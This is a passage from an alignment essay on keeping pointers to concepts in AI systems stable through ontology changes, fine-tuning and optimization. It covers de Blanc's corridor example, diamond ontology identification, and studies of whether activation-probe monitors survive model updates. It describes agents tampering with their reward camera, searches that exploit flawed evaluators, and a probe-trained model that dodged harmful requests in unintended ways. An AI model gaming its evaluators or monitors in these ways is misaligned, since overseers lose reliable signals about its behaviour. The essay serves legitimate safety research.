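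Colours are an easy test, because a colour's redness follows directly from its three input numbers. Neuro-symbolic researchers have anchored concepts in somewhat harder tasks. Marconato and colleagues describe a method by Andolfi and Giunchiglia that takes a small set of labelled examples for each concept and averages their internal representations to form a prototype. The network then has to classify inputs by their distance from the prototypes. If the concepts form separate clusters, this reduces the number of reasoning shortcuts as much as labelling everything would. The method prevented all shortcuts in arithmetic tasks and in two benchmarks with simple shapes, but not in a driving task with real street scenes.

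To anchor "deception" in a large language model, a developer would have to choose labelled examples before anyone knows how the model will represent deception. The model might also learn another representation elsewhere and use it to produce its answers, as it seems to do with the language of a passage. The examples still have to distinguish deception from similar concepts, or training could put one of those in the place the developer chose for deception.

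## What happens to a pointer when the model learns or optimizes

A pointer matched to the right variable can still fail later. Further training can change a model's concepts or move them to other directions in activation space. A system that searches for whatever raises the pointer's reading can also find cases where the reading is wrong, even if those cases are too rare to appear in a test.

### A corridor with one cell too few

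An agent faces what de Blanc calls an ontological crisis when it replaces the model that its goal refers to. Let U be a utility function over the states of the old model, O₀. He proposes a function φ that maps each state of the new model, O₁, to a probability distribution over old states. The agent can then assign each new state its expected utility under that distribution, which he writes as U ∘ φ.

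The names of the states can't help to choose φ, so it has to come from the structure of the two models. De Blanc adds a second map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, which need not be an exact inverse, and looks for a pair of maps that lets either model simulate the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. If Tˣ is the matrix of transition probabilities for action x, and A the matrix of observation probabilities, the best maps minimize

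Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where D is the sum of the KL divergences between matching columns. (The paper prints an extra map in each of the last two terms, which makes the matrix sizes disagree. This version follows its description in words.)

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a hill-climbing program ten times, and the table below shows how the best solution matched the cells of the two corridors. The last row, for an agent that wanted to stand in the third of its four cells, is an addition to his example.

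| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was the third cell | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

The agent with the original goal still goes to the right end. For the other agent, "third from the left" and "next to the right end" used to be the same cell but are now different. The map scores the cell next to the right end higher and gives half credit for the cell third from the left. Whether that is correct depends on why somebody wanted the agent there, and neither model includes that reason.

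Neither map can be perfect, because one model has five cells and the other has four. In the new model, stepping right from cell 2 leads to cell 3. The route through the old model goes from old cell 2 to old cell 3, which φ⁻¹ maps to new cell 3 with a probability of only 28% and to new cell 4 with 72%.

The criterion gives a sensible answer for at least one concept that corresponds to nothing in the new model. In one example, the old model of the ten-cell world includes a green circle that stays behind either the left or the right blue circle, and the agent's goal is for the green circle to be in an even-numbered cell. The new model is the same but has no green circle. The best φ then puts the green circle behind each blue circle with probability one half, so every new state has utility 0.5 and the agent becomes indifferent between them. An agent that also had other goals would pursue those.

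De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It requires finitely many states and the same sensors and actions in both models, and it is too slow for large models. He expected the two maps to be nearly exact whenever the models are nearly the same. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) points out that this leaves many questions open, such as which changes in the number of variables preserve a model's answers.

### Making diamonds when physics changes

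In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015), the difficulty appears as a gap in the definition of a successful agent. Marcus Hutter had modelled an environment as a program M that receives the agent's actions and returns observations, each of which includes a numerical reward. Shane Legg and Hutter then scored an agent A by

Σ_M 2^(−⟨M⟩) R_M(A)

where ⟨M⟩ is the length of the program in bits and R_M(A) is the total reward A receives in it. Simple environments count for more.

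This score is easy to define because the reward is part of the observation. It also favours agents that take over their own input. If the reward depends on smiling faces in a video feed, the agent can put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and guard it. Measuring what happens in the world would require replacing R_M(A) with something like the amount of diamond that exists while the program runs.

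Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses diamond as a deliberately easy target because the amount of diamond has a crisp definition, the number of carbon atoms with covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. The agent in the problem also has unlimited computing power. But M is an arbitrary program, and nothing in its code is labeled "carbon", so someone has to work out which patterns in its memory are atoms. Soares calls this ontology identification. He thinks any detailed and accurate model of our world must have some structure that roughly corresponds to atoms, but in a model based on quantum mechanics the correspondence may be convoluted and have many edge cases.

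A smaller change of theory can also make a pointer ambiguous. Suppose the programmers treat atoms as basic, and the AI later learns that atoms have nuclei. "Carbon" could then mean any nucleus with six protons, or only a nucleus with six protons and six neutrons. About 99% of natural carbon has six neutrons, so both definitions cover almost all of what the programmers have called diamond. But only the first includes a crystal of carbon-14, which is radioactive and slowly turns into nitrogen.

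The corridor gains a cell, carbon splits into several kinds, and atoms turn into patterns in a quantum state. These changes are quite different, which fits the view in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) that ontology identification is an umbrella term for many problems.

### Vague concepts can be continued in several ways

An eighteenth-century altruist deciding whether to eat meat might ask you whether animals have souls. You could explain that souls aren't what matters and describe modern theories of moral status, but the altruist may leave before you finish. You could also answer "yes" or "no" based on what the altruist is trying to find out. If the altruist asks more questions, you can keep translating or gradually introduce concepts that match the world better.

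"Soul" is hard to replace because several things could take its place, such as the ability to suffer, to reason or to make promises. People have all three abilities and stones have none, so the altruist never had to say which one a soul was supposed to explain, but whether pigs qualify depends on that choice.

An AI's concepts could be vague in the same way, because training refines a concept only as far as the training task requires. This is compatible with a weak form of the natural abstraction hypothesis, in which the AI may well have a concept of what the user intends, but a vague one. Someone who retargets the AI's search at that concept might get good behaviour for a while. But once the AI learns finer distinctions, for instance between what users ask for, what they would say after reflection and what makes them stop complaining, the old pointer doesn't determine which of these the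 search should follow.

One proposed remedy is to keep the target in training throughout, for example as part of the reward. As the model becomes more capable, training would also push it to draw the finer distinctions the target depends on. But the designers must be able to specify the target well, because training hard on a weak proxy is dangerous. The remedy also gives up part of the appeal of retargeting, which was that people could set the goal directly. If people have to judge the model's behaviour at every step, the model can again learn to predict their judgments instead of learning the concept.

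### Whether probes survive further training

Even if a concept stays the same, its location in the network may change. The clearest evidence comes from researchers who train a probe on one version of a model and apply it unchanged to a later version. They usually report the AUC, which is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (guessing gives 0.5).

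Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, did this for two models with roughly 2 and 7 billion parameters, four safety properties and twelve kinds of update. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced the AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1 to 3% of cases and made no probe unusable, which Duan defined as having an AUC below 0.70. Fine-tuning caused a drop that large in 43 to 54% of cases and made about 14% of the probes unusable.

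Concepts differed widely around this average. Across all updates, probes for private information dropped by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, probes for harmful requests in 36%, and probes that separate truly unsafe requests from ones that only sound unsafe in 8%. Training the model to remove private information damaged the privacy probes most, which is a problem for anyone who wants to train a behaviour and monitor it with a probe built before the training.

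However, the updated model usually still contained the information, so fine-tuning tends to break the pointer without destroying the concept. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated model recovered most of the lost performance. A method that realigns the activations without any labels repaired all 111 of the cases that needed repair in a targeted test.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them to two successors of each: a chat model and a reasoning model trained on a stronger model's outputs. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC, which started between 0.88 and 0.93, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

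After a 30-degree rotation, the old probe would keep cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between the two kinds of prompt if they formed equal round clouds and nothing else had changed. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88 to 98%, more than expected from the rotation angle in all four families. A probe's output changes only with movement along its weight vector, so part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the output. Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether the prompt starts with "How", and most of them rotated by similar amounts.

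The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos trained his probes on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that both use alarming words, and Duan's most stable monitor used the same set. The distinction between safe and unsafe prompts seems to survive fine-tuning well, but the concept of privacy doesn't seem to.

Tsatsos's probes had a different weakness. The pointer carried over to the next model, but from the start it had partly picked out prompts that only sound harmful. On a second set of prompts from other sources, the base-model probes flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous. When applied to the reasoning models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68% of those requests. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in the new set.

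Steering directions may carry over less well than probes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) used a linear map, fitted on neutral text, to carry probes and steering directions from one model to another. The probes kept 81 to 91% of their performance above chance, while the steering directions kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 pairs of models. In one test, the best direction for detecting a concept differed from the best one for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

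One can also avoid the network's own coordinates. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each input by its angles to a few hundred fixed example inputs, called anchors:

s(u, v) = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

Here u and v are the activations for the input and for one anchor. If an update only rotates the activation space, none of these angles change, so a probe that uses them keeps working. These probes held up better after model updates than ordinary ones. They also carried over between separately trained models, keeping on average at least 85% of their performance above chance. The loss varied widely by task. The AUC for predicting the correct answer to two-choice science questions fell only from 0.994 to 0.992. On TruthfulQA, the test about common misconceptions, it fell from 0.89 to 0.73, a loss of over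 40% of the performance above chance.

Feature dictionaries also vary in how well they survive fine-tuning. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that fine-tuning a Qwen model on mathematical reasoning mainly changed a small subset of its sparse-autoencoder features. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that fine-tuning the image model CLIP made an existing dictionary useless, but that adding a penalty for moving away from the original representations kept it usable. Developers can therefore protect a pointer during training, though a strong penalty might also prevent the model from refining a vague concept.

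### What a search does to an accurate identifier

In the cases so far, the model changed and nobody was trying to raise the pointer's reading. Optimizing for a higher reading can break the pointer even if the model stays the same.

In the cell-by-cell model, the sum of the ten codes was a perfect probe for the blue pair's direction, with a sum of 9 for right and 5 for left. If an optimizer searches the whole latent space for the highest sum, it finds ten 5s, which add up to 50 and represent a meaningless row with a red circle and a blue circle in every cell. The probe's accuracy on all 180 states that can occur is little evidence that it works on the other 60 million.

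Restricting the search to things that could really happen doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent compares plans whose true quality follows a standard normal distribution, so that an average plan scores 0 and about one in 740 scores above 3. The agent can't see the true quality, only the output of a concept identifier. This identifier is exactly right except for one plan in 10,000, which fools it into reporting a 10. The agent picks the plan with the highest reported score:

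| Plans considered | Chance that at least one fools the identifier | Average true quality of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.42 |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 0.00 |

(This assumes that plans that fool the identifier are otherwise average. They could easily be worse.)

Searching through 1,000 plans helps the agent, but when it searches through 100,000, it does no better than if it had picked one at random. The identifier is right 99.99% of the time in both cases, so a tester who checked a few hundred random plans would most likely find no errors.

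### Whether agents have to search this way

Some alignment researchers conclude that designers should avoid any system whose only aim is a high score from an evaluator. The evaluator could be a person, a simulated committee that thinks for thousands of years, or the AI's own concept of diamond. In each case, the system searches for high-scoring plans, and a plan that exploits a flaw in the evaluator scores higher than one that pursues the intended goal. By the same argument, a simpler goal such as "plant flowers" doesn't help much, because its evaluator also has flaws to exploit.

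They contrast a child who wants to work hard at school with one who wants plans that his mother would rate as hard work. The two behave alike while they are young. As the second child gets cleverer, he notices that odd things influence her ratings, such as her liking for one of the teachers, and he starts to use them. The first child has no reason to look for such influences. He may use a rough idea of hard work to compare a handful of plans, but he isn't searching for the plan that most strongly activates that idea.

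The first child stays in the upper rows of the table because he considers few plans, and nothing selects those plans for their ability to fool him. This seems to describe most human decisions well. It is less clear that a very capable AI would stay in those rows, since part of being capable is considering many unusual plans.

Critics and designers have suggested several ways out:

- **Improve the evaluator along with the agent.** Checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one. But this advantage may disappear if the inventor knows how the checker works and designs the plan to get past it.
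- **Choose at random among the good plans.** If the agent picks randomly from the top 1% of ordinary plans in the example, the average quality is about 2.6 however many plans there are, since only 1% of that group consists of plans that fool the identifier. This requires a source of plans that are mostly safe, and it gives up any plan much better than that source normally produces.
- **Train a more robust classifier.** One commenter recalls a robust image classifier for which changing a picture until its label switched from "cat" to "dog" really did make the picture look like a dog. A diamond identifier with this property would produce diamonds when an agent maximized it. Nobody has shown this for concepts like honesty.

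Another objection is that an AI that maximizes will beat one that doesn't. The reply is that the maximizer wastes effort defending its evaluator against its own search. That may be true, but it doesn't settle how much search is best in a competition.

Avoiding this kind of search also does not solve the earlier problem. If an AI pursues a concept that covers both diamonds and a worthless lookalike, it can fill the world with lookalikes without exploiting an error, because the lookalikes fit its concept.

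The risk depends a lot on what people use the pointer for. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model that supplies the signal training optimizes than one that only checks for problems. It argues that exploitation is also more likely if the system understands its situation.

### Training against a probe

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports an experiment on the risky case, in which probes for harmfulness or dishonesty were the only signal for improving a model's behaviour. At each step the model wrote responses, the probe scored the activations, and training pushed the scores towards harmless or honest, with a penalty for drifting from the original model on ordinary requests. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters.

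With a fixed probe, the activations crossed the probe's boundary, but much of the harmful behaviour remained. In the other version of the experiment, the probe was refitted after every update using the changed model's activations on the same labelled texts. Harmful compliance then fell substantially, the model trained for honesty became more honest, and general abilities stayed about the same. A new probe could still detect the concept in the finished models about as well as before, so the training hadn't just hidden the concept.

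This is encouraging for the proposal to keep the target in training, since the pointer followed the concept while both were changing. As a side effect, though, the models seldom refused dangerous requests and often reinterpreted them as harmless ones instead. One model answered a request about a weapon with a recipe for chicken fajitas. That response was harmless, which is all the probe required, but few developers would have described the goal that way. The labels were also about texts that people can judge, and any mistakes in them would remain even though refitting the probe can correct for changes in the model.

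### Which definitions promise stability

A concept's direction may change when the model is updated. If an update replaces every activation h with Bh for some invertible matrix B, old probes and displacements can stop working. Anyone who knows B can repair them, and ordinary unlabeled text may be enough to estimate it. The method with anchors needs no repair, but only if B preserves angles. If the update changes different inputs in different ways, no single matrix describes it. Causal abstraction doesn't guarantee that a concept's representation will stay the same either, but it provides a test that researchers can repeat after every update.

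Natural latents and condensation offer more, because Alice and Bob can be the old and new versions of one model. But they assume that both versions assign the same probabilities to the observations, and learning usually changes those probabilities. A model that learns nuclear physics will also have new questions to answer, such as whether a piece of carbon is radioactive, and condensation may then divide "carbon", which used to be a single unit.

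None of these guarantees covers optimization. They measure error in bits, averaged over ordinary cases, so an identifier that is wrong about one plan in 10,000 would fall within any realistic tolerance. Interchange intervention accuracy, which researchers report for causal abstraction, is also an average. A search over 100,000 plans will almost always choose one of the exceptions, so a definition meant for goals would have to limit the error on every plan the system could find.
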